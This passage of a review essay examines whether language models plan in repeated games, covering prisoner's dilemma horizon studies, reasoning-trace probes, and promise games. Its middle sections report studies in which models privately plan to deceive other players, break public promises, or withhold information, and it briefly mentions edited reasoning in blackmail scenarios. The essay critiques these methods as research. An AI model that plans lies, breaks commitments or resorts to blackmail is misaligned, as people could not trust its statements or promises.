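| Model and δ | Overall cooperation | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD |
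|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, 0.90 | 85.2% | 0.992 | 0.034 | 0.202 | 0.083 |
| Gemini, 0.75 | 76.8% | 0.981 | 0.017 | 0.128 | 0.122 |
| Gemini, 0.25 | 2.2% | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| GPT-4o-mini, 0.90 | 87.6% | 0.992 | 0.155 | 0.333 | 0.089 |
| GPT-4o-mini, 0.75 | 87.1% | 0.995 | 0.185 | 0.559 | 0.160 |
| GPT-4o-mini, 0.25 | 95.7% | 1.000 | 0.167 | no cases | no cases |

Gemini's results are close to what the threshold predicts. Its four probabilities hardly differ between the two longer horizons, then drop to zero at the shortest. A planner facing grim trigger would have no reason to change gradually, although Payne and Alloui-Cros describe the model as becoming progressively more ruthless as the horizon shortens. The fall in overall cooperation from 85.2% to 76.8% may come largely from opening moves, which the four probabilities don't cover.

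Payne and Alloui-Cros's figures suggest that GPT-4o-mini kept the same strategy at the short horizon, although they say it collapsed into unconditional cooperation. It still retaliated in five of the six recorded cases where an opponent had exploited it. Matches lasted 1.33 rounds on average, so most of its moves were opening moves, when it had nothing to retaliate against. A fixed rule of opening with cooperation and usually punishing defection will produce more cooperation in shorter matches, which would explain why GPT-4o-mini seems to have done the opposite of what the incentives required. The evidence is thin, though, because GPT-4o-mini made only 194 moves in this tournament before it died out, and Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each condition once.

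The four probabilities also show that a model's play can differ from the strategy it states. In one rationale, Gemini names tit-for-tat, explains it and recommends it. A tit-for-tat player always cooperates after DC, but Gemini did so at most 20% of the time, which is closer to grim trigger. A rationale is only a loose statement of strategy, since nobody asked the model to commit to a plan privately or promise one publicly. *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025) removes the difference between stated and played strategy by converting each strategy a model writes into a Python program that then plays the game.

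### Did the rationales determine the moves?

Payne and Alloui-Cros had two language models code a tenth of the rationales for references to the horizon. Where the coders agreed, Gemini's rationales mentioned it 65% of the time when δ was 0.90, 55% at 0.75 and 99% at 0.25. For the OpenAI models the figures were 58%, 43% and 30%, the last from only ten rationales. (The paper also gives overall rates of 94% for Gemini and 76% for OpenAI, which are too high to be averages of its figures for the separate tournaments.)

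Mentioning the horizon had no consistent relationship with cooperation. When δ was 0.75, Gemini cooperated in 62.5% of the sampled moves whose rationales mentioned the horizon and 81.6% of the others. At 0.90, the figures were 87.2% and 85.3%. At 0.25, where Gemini's play changed most, 146 of the 148 rationales mentioned the horizon, leaving only two for comparison.

Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that the rationale shows the model's decision process, because the model generates the rationale and the move as one continuous text. The rationale could therefore influence the move, but the four-in-a-row experiments found that much of the text before a move could be deleted without changing the move. Correlations between rationales and moves cannot establish this influence either, because the state of the game may determine both.

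One of Gemini's mistakes is more informative. In the sample from the shortest games, Gemini cooperated in only one of the 146 cases where it mentioned the horizon. Its rationale in that case gave the expected length of the match as 4 rounds instead of 1.33, apparently because it treated the 75% chance of ending as the chance of continuing. This error explains the move better than the position alone, since Gemini defected in the other 145 cases. But this is a single case, and Gemini might have cooperated anyway and produced a number to support that choice. Researchers could check by writing the wrong figure into other rationales and letting the model choose again.

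GPT-4o-mini could correctly state how likely the game was to end without drawing the usual conclusion that a high chance of ending favors defection. In one rationale, it notes that this chance is 75%, then cooperates because doing so "could foster trust".

### Same future, different words

*Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Zheng, Zhou and Wang, 2025) tested six models from 2024 and 2025 under the conditions of an earlier experiment with people. The four payoffs were 100, 65, 35 and 10, so cooperating is a best response to grim trigger only when δ is at least (100 − 65)/(100 − 35), or 0.54. As δ rose from 0 to 0.5 to 0.75, people cooperated 9%, 27% and 38% of the time, while the models averaged 33%, 38% and 38%. Only the step from 0.5 to 0.75 crosses the threshold, and no model's cooperation rate rose by as much as one percentage point at that step.

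Like the Blocksworld renaming experiment, the study also tests the effect of wording, though by accident. It describes the same game both as having no chance of a second round and as lasting exactly one round. Claude 3.5 Sonnet cooperated 100% of the time under the first description and 37.5% under the second, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet cooperated 62.5% and 25% of the time. The reasoning models o1 and DeepSeek-R1 almost always defected, which is consistent with either a fixed rule or planning that assumes opponents will defect.

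Huynh and colleagues multiplied every payoff by 10 or by 0.1. This doesn't change the best choice, so a planner should ignore it, but GPT-4o became more selfish as the payoffs shrank. Mistral Large tended to do the opposite.

Other studies find more sensitivity to the future. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) used a donation game, in which a player can give up some of its own reward to benefit someone else, and varied how much future rewards counted. Most models cooperated more when those future rewards counted for more, and the effect was clearest in reasoning models.

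*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models, mostly in games with a stated length of ten rounds. In cooperation games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87% of the time in the first round, stayed above 54% through the ninth and dropped to 0% in the tenth. Against tit-for-tat or grim trigger, the best possible play is to cooperate until the last round and then defect. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the last round, and GPT-5 Nano almost never cooperated in any round. The earlier contrast between a ruthless Google model and a trusting OpenAI one therefore did not last, although the newest models played each combination of game and opponent only once.

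Both final-round results are hard to interpret. Gemini 3 Pro may have worked out that nobody could punish a defection in the last round, or it may have learned from game theory texts that players defect then. Claude may have cooperated because it didn't look ahead, or it may have looked ahead and still cooperated because it valued something other than points.

Affonso also compares the Gemini 3 models to grim trigger, because they cooperated after less than 3% of their opponents' defections, compared with 4% to 9% for most Claude models. But tit-for-tat never cooperates after an opponent's defection either. Distinguishing the two strategies would require looking at what a model does after it defects and its opponent does not retaliate.

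None of these studies used a stricter test, which would change the threshold while keeping the horizon fixed. Suppose δ is 0.6 and the payoff for mutual defection rises from 1 to 2. The threshold for cooperating against grim trigger rises from 1/2 to 2/3. Cooperating is worth 7.5 points in both cases, but the value of defecting rises from 6.5 to 8, so a planner should switch to defecting. A model that has only learned to cooperate in long games and defect in short ones would not change its move.

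### A horizon the players did not know

An experimenter can also mistakenly conclude that a model has or lacks foresight. The first release of *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (Pechon-Elkins and Chun, 2026) judged cooperation by backward induction, which treats every act of cooperation as an error. Defecting is safe in a known last round. If both players will defect in round 15, cooperating in round 14 can't earn cooperation later, so both should defect then too, and the same reasoning applies back to the first round.

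Pechon-Elkins and Chun report in their corrected version that the players never knew how many rounds a game would last. Every game lasted 15 rounds, but the prompt showed only the current round number. Cooperation can be rational in a game of unknown length, so the original standard did not apply.

A second fault made models appear to react to the approaching end of the game. Some models used up their token limit on hidden reasoning and returned nothing, and the software recorded each empty answer as a defection. This happened in 78% of Kimi K2's moves. Recorded cooperation across all models fell to 76% by the later rounds, but among real answers it stayed between 89% and 95%. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) also counts an answer as a defection in its ten-round games if the software still cannot read it after one retry.

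### Reading belief and action after every sentence

None of these experiments shows how a model gets from its view of the opponent to a move. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) follows both the view and the move through the reasoning trace of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a small open reasoning model. The model played 250 games of 30 rounds, 50 against each of five opponents: always cooperate, always defect, random, tit-for-tat and grim trigger. The prompt gave the payoffs, the history of the previous ten rounds and the 70% chance of another round, but did not name the opponent's strategy.

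The researchers cut each trace after every sentence and asked the model two multiple-choice questions: which of the five strategies the opponent was using, and whether to cooperate or defect. They recorded the probability the model gave to each answer. The table compares these probabilities before the first sentence and after the last.

| Opponent | Best reply | Opponent identified | Probability of best reply |
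|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | Defect | 2% → 88% | 27% → 83% |
| Always defect | Defect | 91% → 96% | 34% → 94% |
| Random | Defect | 0% → 26% | 32% → 87% |
| Grim trigger | Cooperate until it is triggered, then defect | 10% → 21% | 41% → 88% |
| Tit-for-tat | Cooperate | 49% → 51% | 71% → 35% |

Reasoning clearly affected the model's move. Before reasoning, the model leaned towards cooperation, with a probability between 66% and 73%, against every opponent against which the best move never changes. After reasoning, it leaned towards defection against all of them. Defection was right against three of these opponents but wrong against tit-for-tat, against which the model would have played better without reasoning. This shared lean towards defection also explains how the model could play well against the random opponent while rarely identifying it.

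Tirapongprasert and colleagues describe defection as the model's robust default under uncertainty. It is robust in a single round, but less so in a repeated game. After ten rounds of mutual defection, tit-for-tat, a triggered grim trigger and always defect have all left the same record, so the model, like researchers watching ordinary play, cannot tell which strategy produced it. A player who looks ahead could find out more by cooperating once. This loses a point, but only tit-for-tat would respond with cooperation. With a 70% chance of each further round, restoring cooperation is worth 7 points and continuing to defect is worth 3.3, so cooperating once is worthwhile if the model gives tit-for-tat a probability above about 22%. In the last ten rounds of games against tit-for-tat, the model still gave tit-for-tat an average probability of 43%, although the values in individual games included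 very high and very low ones. Even so, its probability of defecting rose from 55% in the first ten rounds to 73% in the last ten.

Each defection by the model also made its next one more likely. Tit-for-tat defected in return, the history filled with mutual defections, and the opponent began to look like one that always defects. In 94.6% of the tit-for-tat rounds where the model ended up misidentifying the opponent, it had the right answer earlier in the trace. In one of these rounds, the model was almost certain the opponent was playing tit-for-tat, but it abandoned that belief within a few sentences of revisiting one of its own old defections in the history.

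The 94.6% figure is weaker evidence of faulty reasoning than it seems. The model already favoured tit-for-tat in about half of these games before it wrote anything, and its belief varied widely as it reasoned, so the right answer had many chances to rank first. When the last ten rounds fit several strategies equally well, giving up the right one is not necessarily a mistake in reasoning.

The horizon is a weakness here too. The prompt gave a 70% chance of another round, yet every game lasted 30 rounds. If the stated chance were true, only about three games in 100,000 would last that long. By round 20, the length of the game is already good evidence against the 70%, so it's unclear which horizon a planner should have used.

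### Does the earlier belief cause the later action?

The belief usually settled well before the action. At the median, it stopped changing 29% of the way through the trace against an opponent that always defected, 40% against one that always cooperated, 67% against one that played randomly, 82% against grim trigger and 88% against tit-for-tat. The action settled at 98%. Tirapongprasert and colleagues also fitted a Granger model, which tests whether past changes in one series help to predict later changes in another. For all five opponents, changes in belief predicted later changes in action better than changes in action predicted later changes in belief.

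We would expect this order if the belief determined the action, but also if the model had learned to write about the opponent first, then the payoffs, then the decision. A question about the opponent becomes easy once the text has described the opponent, as does a question about the move once the text has announced it. In the second case, both readings would follow the layout of the trace, and the Granger model would show one leading the other even if the belief did not influence the choice.

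The researchers removed one sentence at a time from the model's reasoning and measured how much its predictions for later sentences changed. In one round against an opponent that always cooperates, removing the remark that the opponent had consistently cooperated affected the later sentences in which the belief settled, so the sentences depend on one another. But the researchers left the rest of the trace as the model had first written it, mainly measured the effect on that text rather than on the final move, and never changed the belief itself.

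Researchers could test whether a model's belief about its opponent affects its move by inserting "the opponent copies my last move" halfway through a reasoning trace and letting the model continue. If the model then cooperated more often, the belief would have influenced the action, but the test wouldn't show how. The model might work out that a tit-for-tat player will punish defection, or it might have a stored rule that cooperation is the right answer to tit-for-tat. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could insert the same sentence and also lower the chance of another round from 70% to 20%. Only a model that works out the consequences should go back to defecting.

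### Longer memory with the same future

*The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) varied how much of the past a model could see while holding the stated chance of another round at 99%. Two or three copies of the same model played for up to 500 rounds, and each could see between 0 and 80 earlier rounds. Cooperation fell with longer histories in 18 of the 28 combinations of seven models and four games. In the prisoner's dilemma, five of the models almost always cooperated once they could see at least one earlier round, but GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92% of the time when it could see two rounds and 21% when it could see 80.

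The extra history would not affect a tit-for-tat player, which uses only the last round. A planner would change its play only if the older rounds helped it predict the partner's responses. GPT-OSS-20B's decline in cooperation therefore rules out a memory-one rule, and the simplest explanation is a reactive policy with a longer memory, in which old defections keep prompting new ones. In a trust game, Liu and colleagues replaced 78 of the 80 visible rounds with invented cooperation, and cooperation largely recovered. This shows that the content of the history matters more than its length, but it doesn't rule out planning, because a planner would also trust a partner with a better record.

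Written reasoning often made the decline worse. In the most extreme case, with 80 rounds visible, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated 100% of the time when it answered immediately but only 7% of the time when it reasoned first. The researchers suggest that listing past defections in the reasoning makes retaliation easier to justify.

Traces from the combinations in which cooperation survived contained more forward-looking language. To test whether such reasoning protects cooperation, Liu and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on traces selected for long-term reasoning. The traces came from a public goods game, in which players contribute to a shared pot. After this training, the model's cooperation with 80 visible rounds rose from 85% to 100% in the prisoner's dilemma and from 35% to 100% in the trust game, although it had trained on neither.

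But 98% of the selected traces ended in cooperation, so the model may have learned to cooperate and to talk about the future while doing so. Liu and colleagues tested it only with a 99% chance of another round, where both explanations predict the same moves. If that chance were 10%, a model that had learned to look ahead should defect in the prisoner's dilemma, while one that had learned to cooperate would still cooperate.

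## Private plans and public promises in repeated games

In the prisoner's dilemma studies, models explained their moves, but nobody asked them to choose a move in advance and then checked whether they made it. *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama-4-Maverick. It reports that when a model broke a public promise, it had usually written a private plan to break it.

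### Plan, promise, action

Each game has five players, and each round has three stages. Each model first states privately what it intends to do, what it will tell the others and how it will react to their announcements. The models then announce their intended actions in turn, so later speakers see what earlier ones said. Finally, each model sees all the announcements and chooses an action, which can differ from the one it announced. After the round, it rates how much it trusts each of the others, and these ratings appear in its next planning prompt.

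The researchers ran 20 games of ten rounds in each of 126 conditions. Eighteen conditions used five copies of one model, and the rest mixed two models. This gives about 126,000 agent-rounds, each being one player's part in one round.

Shi and colleagues call it promise deception when the announcement differs from the plan, and commitment breaking when the action differs from the announcement. The premeditation rate is

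(agent-rounds with both promise deception and commitment breaking) / (agent-rounds with commitment breaking).

In the Diner's Dilemma, for example, five people split a restaurant bill equally. The expensive dish is worth $10 to the person eating it and costs $8, while the cheap one is worth $5 and costs $2. Suppose a model plans to order the expensive dish, announces the cheap one and then orders the expensive one, while the other four order the cheap one. The bill is $16, so each player pays $3.20. The model gains $6.80 and the others gain $1.80 each. This is a premeditated broken promise because the model announced a dish it didn't plan to order and then didn't order it.

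If the model had planned to order cheap, announced cheap and then ordered expensive, the broken promise would count as impulsive. If it had planned to order expensive, announced cheap and then ordered cheap, it would have planned a lie but kept its promise, and the round would not count toward the premeditation rate.

### How the rates vary

The table covers the groups made up of a single model. It gives the share of promises broken, with the premeditation rate in brackets.

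| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama-4-Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma | 96.7% (99.9%) | 26.7% (98.1%) | 98.4% (99.8%) |
| El Farol Bar: go or stay home; going pays only if fewer than half go | 49.3% (32.3%) | 36.6% (73.8%) | 98.6% (100%) |
| Volunteer's Dilemma: one player must bear a cost or all lose | 29.2% (4.5%) | 61.9% (44.4%) | 65.7% (87.0%) |
| Tragedy of the Commons: catch 0–5 fish; the lake collapses above a total of 15 | 74.2% (54.2%) | 53.8% (89.2%) | 10.2% (27.7%) |
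| Public Goods: put 0–5 tokens into a shared pot | 25.5% (92.2%) | 19.8% (91.9%) | 87.6% (94.6%) |
| Weakest Link: choose effort 0–5; the lowest effort sets the reward | 15.3% (75.8%) | 0% (no cases) | 25.0% (75.2%) |

Taken together, the models broke about half their promises, and about 79% of the broken ones count as premeditated. The rate is above 99% in the three conditions with the most broken promises. (The paper also says that it exceeds 96% for GPT-5.2 in El Farol, but its own breakdown gives 32.3%.)

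Some rates of broken promises changed sharply over the ten rounds. In the Diner's Dilemma, Claude broke every promise in the first round and 6% in the second. But its average payoff stayed at about $2.00, which is what each player gets when all five order the expensive dish, so Claude was still ordering the expensive dish and had begun to announce it truthfully. In Public Goods, its rate fell from 100% to 8%, and its payoffs imply that its behaviour changed too, with its average contribution rising from nothing to about two tokens. GPT-5.2's rate rose from 10% to 33% in the Volunteer's Dilemma.

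Payoffs differed widely in mixed groups. When a single Llama player announced first among four Claude players in the Diner's Dilemma, it averaged $0.02 per round, while the Claude players averaged $2.62. Shi and colleagues suggest that Llama, unlike the other models, treats announcements as commitments. However, Llama's order matched what the Claude players had announced only 55% of the time. When it played with copies of itself, Llama ordered the cheap dish even though the others had announced the expensive one. Its low payoff could therefore come from a general tendency to order the cheap dish rather than from trust in announcements.

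### A missing condition in the formula

According to the paper's text, a broken promise does not count as premeditated if the action matches neither the announcement nor the plan. The printed formula leaves this condition out. The omission makes no difference in a game with two actions, because if the action and the plan both differ from the announcement, they must be the same.

Tragedy of the Commons, Public Goods and Weakest Link each offer six choices, from 0 to 5. Suppose a model in Public Goods plans to contribute 0 tokens, announces 5 and contributes 3. The formula counts this as premeditated, although the plan did not predict a contribution of 3. The published breakdown sorts all agent-rounds into four categories, with none specifically for such cases, so the reported rates probably follow the formula. The premeditation rates for these three games may therefore be too high, though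 by how much can't be determined from the published figures.

### Why an accurate plan may not matter

For the two-action games, the same breakdown shows how often the action matched the private plan, whether or not the model kept its promise.

| Action matched the plan | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama-4-Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma | 99.9% | 99.5% | 99.4% |
| El Farol Bar | 61.5% | 68.4% | 100% |
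| Volunteer's Dilemma | 53.7% | 64.4% | 90.5% |

The near-perfect matches come from conditions in which the model rarely varied its action. The payoffs show that GPT-5.2 ordered the expensive dish every time, and that Llama ordered the cheap dish about 99% of the time and stayed home from the bar in all but one of 1,000 agent-rounds. As with the free queen in chess, the situation alone could produce both the text and the action. In the Diner's Dilemma, switching to the expensive dish adds $5 of enjoyment and only $1.20 to the player's share of the bill, whatever the others order. Without the three conditions that had the most broken promises, the overall premeditation rate falls from 79% to 69%.

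Llama's behaviour at the bar also shows that a premeditated lie doesn't require much foresight. In nearly every round, all five players announced that they would go and then stayed home, earning nothing. A player who expected the others to stay home again could have gone and earned $10.

Plans predicted GPT-5.2's and Claude's actions much less well in El Farol and the Volunteer's Dilemma, where the best action depends on what the others do. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, a volunteer gets nothing and everyone else gets $1, but if nobody volunteers, everyone loses $5. *The Structure of Deception* (Shi, 2026), a master's thesis that includes this study, suggests that GPT-5.2 sincerely offers to volunteer and then withdraws when it sees that others have offered too. That would explain why only 4.5% of its broken promises count as premeditated.

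Such a withdrawal could still have been planned. The planning prompt asks how the model will react to the announcements, and a plan to volunteer unless someone else offers would predict the withdrawal. But the premeditation rate uses only the single action the model says it intends, so this broken promise would count as impulsive.

If GPT-5.2 was planning, it did not plan very far ahead. The other four players see much the same announcements and have the same reason to withdraw. GPT-5.2's average payoff of −$0.73 implies that between 15% and 26% of rounds had no volunteer.

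The prompts for the announcement and the final action also repeat the model's intended action and its reason. As with the decision tag in poker, a match with the plan may show only that the model can copy what it wrote earlier, not that the plan works as a commitment in Bratman's sense.

### Did the protocol create the premeditation?

The planning prompt has separate questions about what the model will do and what it will announce, which suggests that the two might differ. In an earlier experiment with the same six games, Shi assigned announcements to nine other models and did not include a planning stage. The models broke 56.6% of these promises. For most models, a judge found that the reasoning behind the majority of broken promises either did not mention the announcement or did not acknowledge breaking it. The earlier experiment used different models and single-round games, so the planning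 stage is only one possible reason for the contrast.

In *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues asked whether premeditation comes from the models or from the way researchers test them. Their study is usually called Strategic Silence. Four copies of GPT-5.4 gather food, water and gold in four regions and supply a shared settlement that uses up food and water every round. Each player sees only its own region. It writes a private plan, may send messages, and then acts. Players get no payoff table and don't have to announce anything. Each player's goal is a single sentence, such as ensuring that the settlement survives or ending with the most resources.

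A program counted a message as deceptive if it did not match what the sender had personally seen. A language model then judged whether the sender's private plan expressed an intention to deceive in that way. A plan to withhold information, followed by silence, also counted as premeditated deception. The study covered 150 games and 6,000 agent-rounds.

| Goals | Deceptive messages | Agent-rounds with planned deception | Agent-rounds with unplanned deception | Messages per agent-round |
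|---|---|---|---|---|
| All players want the settlement to survive | 28.65% | 4.75% | 20.10% | 0.86 |
| Mixed | 19.31% | 10.15% | 12.20% | 0.74 |
| All players want the most resources | 21.65% | 24.65% | 6.15% | 0.41 |

Shi contrasts the 24.65% in the last row with premeditation rates above 96% in the promise games. But the 24.65% is a share of all agent-rounds, while the promise-game rates are shares of broken promises. Of the agent-rounds with deception, 19%, 45% and 80% in the three rows involved planned deception.

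Most of the planned deception consisted of keeping quiet, since between 61% and 93% of the agent-rounds with planned deception contained no deceptive message. The closest equivalent to a broken promise is an agent-round in which the player sent a deceptive message. The deception appeared in the private plan in only about 8%, 11% and 22% of these agent-rounds, far below the 79% in the promise games.

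Still, many of the "deceptive" messages may be mistakes, so this does not show that the promise protocol created the premeditation. The program counted a true report as fabrication if the sender had heard it from another player and never visited the region. In one printed example, from a smaller model, a player whose goal is to save the settlement reports three units of water in a forest that has none, in the first round, when it has no evident reason to lie. Models do not plan their mistakes, so counting them as deception lowers the share of deception that was planned.

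The prompt is also less neutral than Shi and colleagues describe it. They write that no prompt refers to deception or strategy, but this one tells players to consider what is in their interest to share or keep private, and asks for "your strategy, including what you will/won't share". A model that fills in this line will often name something it won't share, and if it then sends no message, the judge can count the round as premeditated. This wording may explain much of the finding that planned deception mostly takes the form of silence.

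Strategic Silence removed the required announcement and the payoffs but still required a plan. The model writes its messages right after the plan, in the same response, and sees the plan again before it acts. The study therefore cannot show whether asking for a plan causes the premeditation. Its main results also come from one model at low reasoning effort. An appendix to the draft thesis gives the rate of planned deception among competitive players as 42.35% instead of 24.65%, perhaps because it used an earlier version of the judging method.

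### Swapping the plan

A more decisive experiment would stop a game just before the final action and change only the private plan, keeping the rules, history and announcements the same. Researchers could delete the plan or replace it with one for a different action.

Deleting a model's plan can be misleading as the only test of whether the model follows it. In *The Default Trap*, Li, Ning and Kong (2026) gave a model customer-service tasks and a plan that said which of two pieces of information, A or B, to look up first. In the retail tasks, GPT-5.6 Luna looked up A first 90.9% of the time when the plan put A first, 84.9% with no plan and 0.3% when the plan put B first. Deleting the A-first plan therefore lowered the rate by 6 percentage points, while swapping it for the B-first plan lowered it by 91. The model usually chose A even without a plan, so deletion hid how closely it followed plans.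 Similarly, *From Plan to Action* (2026) found that two coding models included a certain step less often when their plan left it out than when they had no plan.

The same problem would arise with GPT-5.2 in the Diner's Dilemma, because it would probably order the expensive dish even without its plan to do so. A plan to order the cheap dish would be a much better test.

A replacement plan should be one the model might have written itself. *Thought Branches* (2025) edited models' reasoning in scenarios where they could resort to blackmail. Handwritten sentences and sentences borrowed from other contexts had small effects. Sentences that the model generated when it rewrote its reasoning from the same point had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating blackmail. For the promise games, researchers could therefore run the planning stage many times on the same prompt and swap plans that differ.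 This should be easier in El Farol than in the Diner's Dilemma, where GPT-5.2's plans hardly varied.

They would also have to account for the public announcement, because the model wrote it while it could see the original plan. *Plans Fade Fast* (2026) had a similar problem when it removed an agent's plan from the agent's history, because the agent's later responses could reintroduce parts of it. That study comes close to the deletion test, but it measured changes in the network's activations and discarded the new actions.

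No one appears to have swapped a model's private plan in a repeated game with promises. The nearest experiments swap reasoning in other tasks. Okcu and colleagues took the beginning of a reasoning trace from one decision in their grid world and inserted it into another decision. When they made the model choose immediately, its move followed the inserted text. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) swapped reasoning between pairs of prompts that differed only in whether a log file was locked at the start. Qwen3-8B's actions largely followed the reasoning it received, even when the file's lock status changed later in the task. With Qwen3.5-9B, a swap made little difference once the lock status had changed.

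These results suggest that a swapped plan would change at least some actions in the promise games. But the plan names an intended action, so a model could follow it like an instruction, without considering the consequences. Researchers could test this by changing only the forecast that supports the plan. Suppose three of the other players in El Farol have announced they will go, and the model plans to go because players who announce this usually stay home. Researchers would leave the intended action as "go" but change the forecast to one in which these players usually do go. A model that uses the forecast should then stay home.

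## Making the plan govern the action: search, executors and written programs

Replacing a model's plan or forecast with a different one can show whether the model acts on it. Engineers can also build a system in which the plan must determine the move. A search program can choose the move from the model's forecasts, an executor can carry out the model's plan step by step, or the model can write a program that plays in its place. The language model is only one part of each system, so the system may plan even if the model doesn't.

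### Search outside the model

Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024), in *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, trained a network called the multi-action-value model (MAV). It has 2.7 billion parameters and the architecture of Google's Gemini models, but it learned only from text records of chess, Chess960 (chess with a shuffled back row), Connect Four and Hex. Given a position, MAV writes out the legal moves and the player's chance of winning after each one. Given a position and a move, it writes out the next position. It can therefore both evaluate moves and model the environment.

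For chess, the chances of winning came from Stockfish. If c is Stockfish's score in centipawns,

chance of winning = 50% + 50% × (2 / (1 + e^(−0.00368208c)) − 1),

so an advantage of one pawn gives about 59%. MAV can play by simply choosing the move with the highest estimate. Used this way it is a reactive policy, although its judgement comes from an engine that did look ahead.

In external search, a separate program runs a Monte Carlo tree search using MAV. This search grows the tree gradually instead of examining every line to a fixed depth.

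1. MAV lists and estimates the legal moves in the current position. The program turns the estimates into starting probabilities, P(move) = (1 − ε) × (softmax over the k best moves) + ε / (number of legal moves). The ε term ensures that every legal move has some chance of attention.
2. The program follows a path down the tree. At each position it favours moves that have a high starting probability, have led to good results so far, or have had few visits.
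3. When the path reaches a position that is new to the tree, MAV writes out that position and estimates its moves. The highest estimate becomes the value of the position.
4. The program passes this value back to every position on the path and starts again from the top. After a set number of these simulations, it chooses a move from the results.

MAV supplies all the forecasts and evaluations, but the search program chooses the move. If MAV's evaluation of a position deep in the tree changed, the move could change too, even if its estimates for the current position stayed the same. The system therefore plans by construction, whether or not MAV plans internally.

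Without search, MAV's estimated chess rating was 2923. It rose to 2988 with 100 simulations per move, 3131 with 500 and 3209 with 2,000. A player with the 286-point advantage gained from 2,000 simulations should score about 84% against the lower-rated player. The scale comes from a rating list for chess engines playing blitz, and the searching versions would be too slow for blitz, so the absolute ratings mean less than the differences. In Connect Four, search added at least 244 points, although some of that gain may come from a better method of scoring moves, which only the searching versions used.

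Search helps here because MAV's forecasts are reliable. It wrote the correct next position at least 99.6% of the time, even on randomly generated boards unlike any in normal play. This fits the analysis by Jiang and colleagues, in which a longer planning horizon helps only if the model of the environment is accurate enough.

### Search written out by the model

In internal search, the model does the whole search in one response, without an outside program. Schultz and colleagues trained MAV to do this by continuing its training on search trees written as text. The prompt sets the breadth and depth of the tree. The model estimates the values of the legal moves in the current position, takes the most promising ones, writes out the position after each and estimates the values of the opponent's replies. It continues to the set depth, uses the minimax rule to pass the values back up the tree and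 states its move.

In one example, the model's first estimates favour a move to d6. It then looks one ply further along its three best lines and switches to a capture on g6, the only winning move. The model's rating rose steadily with the size of the tree, up to four candidates and two further plies. (These ratings aren't directly comparable with those for external search, because the researchers stopped the games once one side was ahead by the equivalent of 12 pawns.)

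Dionisopoulos and colleagues found that written tree search made poor training data for chess. MAV had an advantage over their model because it could already evaluate positions and keep track of the board when it started to learn search. It could therefore make good estimates of the positions at the ends of the branches.

MAV can choose a move that its written tree doesn't support, but little in its training encouraged this. It learned by imitating trees that ended in the move they supported, and no later stage of reinforcement learning rewarded it for the right move regardless of the tree. In the experiments by Kim and colleagues, that kind of reward caused the reasoning and the moves to diverge. MAV's ratings also rose with larger trees, which suggests that the trees help. A more direct test would be to change a value in a finished tree and have the model choose again, but Schultz and colleagues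 did not do this.

### Predicting one step ahead in words

In *Cogito, Ergo Ludo*, Wang, Wu and Xu (2025) had a small general-purpose model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, play Minesweeper, Frozen Lake (crossing ice without falling into a hole) and Sokoban (pushing boxes onto targets). They initially gave it the available actions but not the rules. Before each move, the model predicted in ordinary language what position and reward would follow from each action, then picked the action with the most favourable prediction. After games, it revised a written rulebook and a playbook of strategic advice, while reinforcement learning trained it on whether it won.

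The agent's success rate reached 54% in Minesweeper, 84% in Sokoban and 97% in Frozen Lake. An untrained version with the correct rules succeeded 26% of the time in Minesweeper, but this comparison can't separate the effect of the predictions from that of the training. When Wang and colleagues removed the rulebook, the agent barely improved at Minesweeper, so the rulebook mattered, but they did not test the effect of removing the predictions.

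The agent looks only one action ahead. A reward arrives only when the game is won, so the predicted reward is zero for almost every action and cannot help the model choose. The choice depends instead on how promising the next position seems, as with the myopic rule in four-in-a-row. Looking one action ahead can still prevent serious mistakes. In Sokoban, a model that predicts a push will leave a box in a corner, and knows that boxes cannot leave corners, has a good reason not to make that push. But the same model writes the predictions and makes the choice, and no program checks that the choice follows from the predictions.

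Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Code Owns the Simulation, Jev Owns the Evaluation*, separated the two jobs. Jev is a model that gives a probability for each option on a list, without writing any reasoning. It played one-shot games with three actions per player against an opponent described as rational. In games where the action with the highest average payoff was not the best reply, Jev chose correctly 33% of the time, no better than chance. But when the researchers asked it in a separate call what the opponent would do, it was right 90% of the time across all the games.

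Writing Jev's own prediction into the prompt for its next call raised its accuracy in these misleading games to 94%. In 24 of the 26 calls where the prediction was wrong, Jev still gave the best reply to it, which is unusually clear evidence that the prediction determined the choice.

The same division of labour worked in ALFWorld, a set of household tasks played as a text game. When told to put a clean butter knife in a drawer, Jev on its own carried the dirty knife straight to the drawer. A program then tried every available command in a copy of the game and listed what the player would see and could do next. Jev could now read that going to the sink would let it wash the knife, so it went there. The share of tasks it solved rose from 31% to 87%. Running commands in the copy provides the lookahead, and Jev only compares the results. A robot in a real kitchen has no such copy and would need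 a good simulation instead.

### Agents that depart from their own plans

An executor addresses a different weak point, the step from a finished plan to the actions. Most language-model agents work in a loop known as ReAct, in which the model writes brief reasoning, takes one action, reads the result and repeats. Adding a plan to the prompt doesn't change this loop, so the agent can still ignore the plan.

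In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. Three open models first chose one of four kinds of plan and wrote it out. A *predefined* plan is a fixed list of steps, a *sequential* plan allows revision after each step, a *hierarchical* plan divides the task into subgoals, and a *search* plan contains competing alternatives. An ordinary ReAct agent then received the plan and carried out the task.

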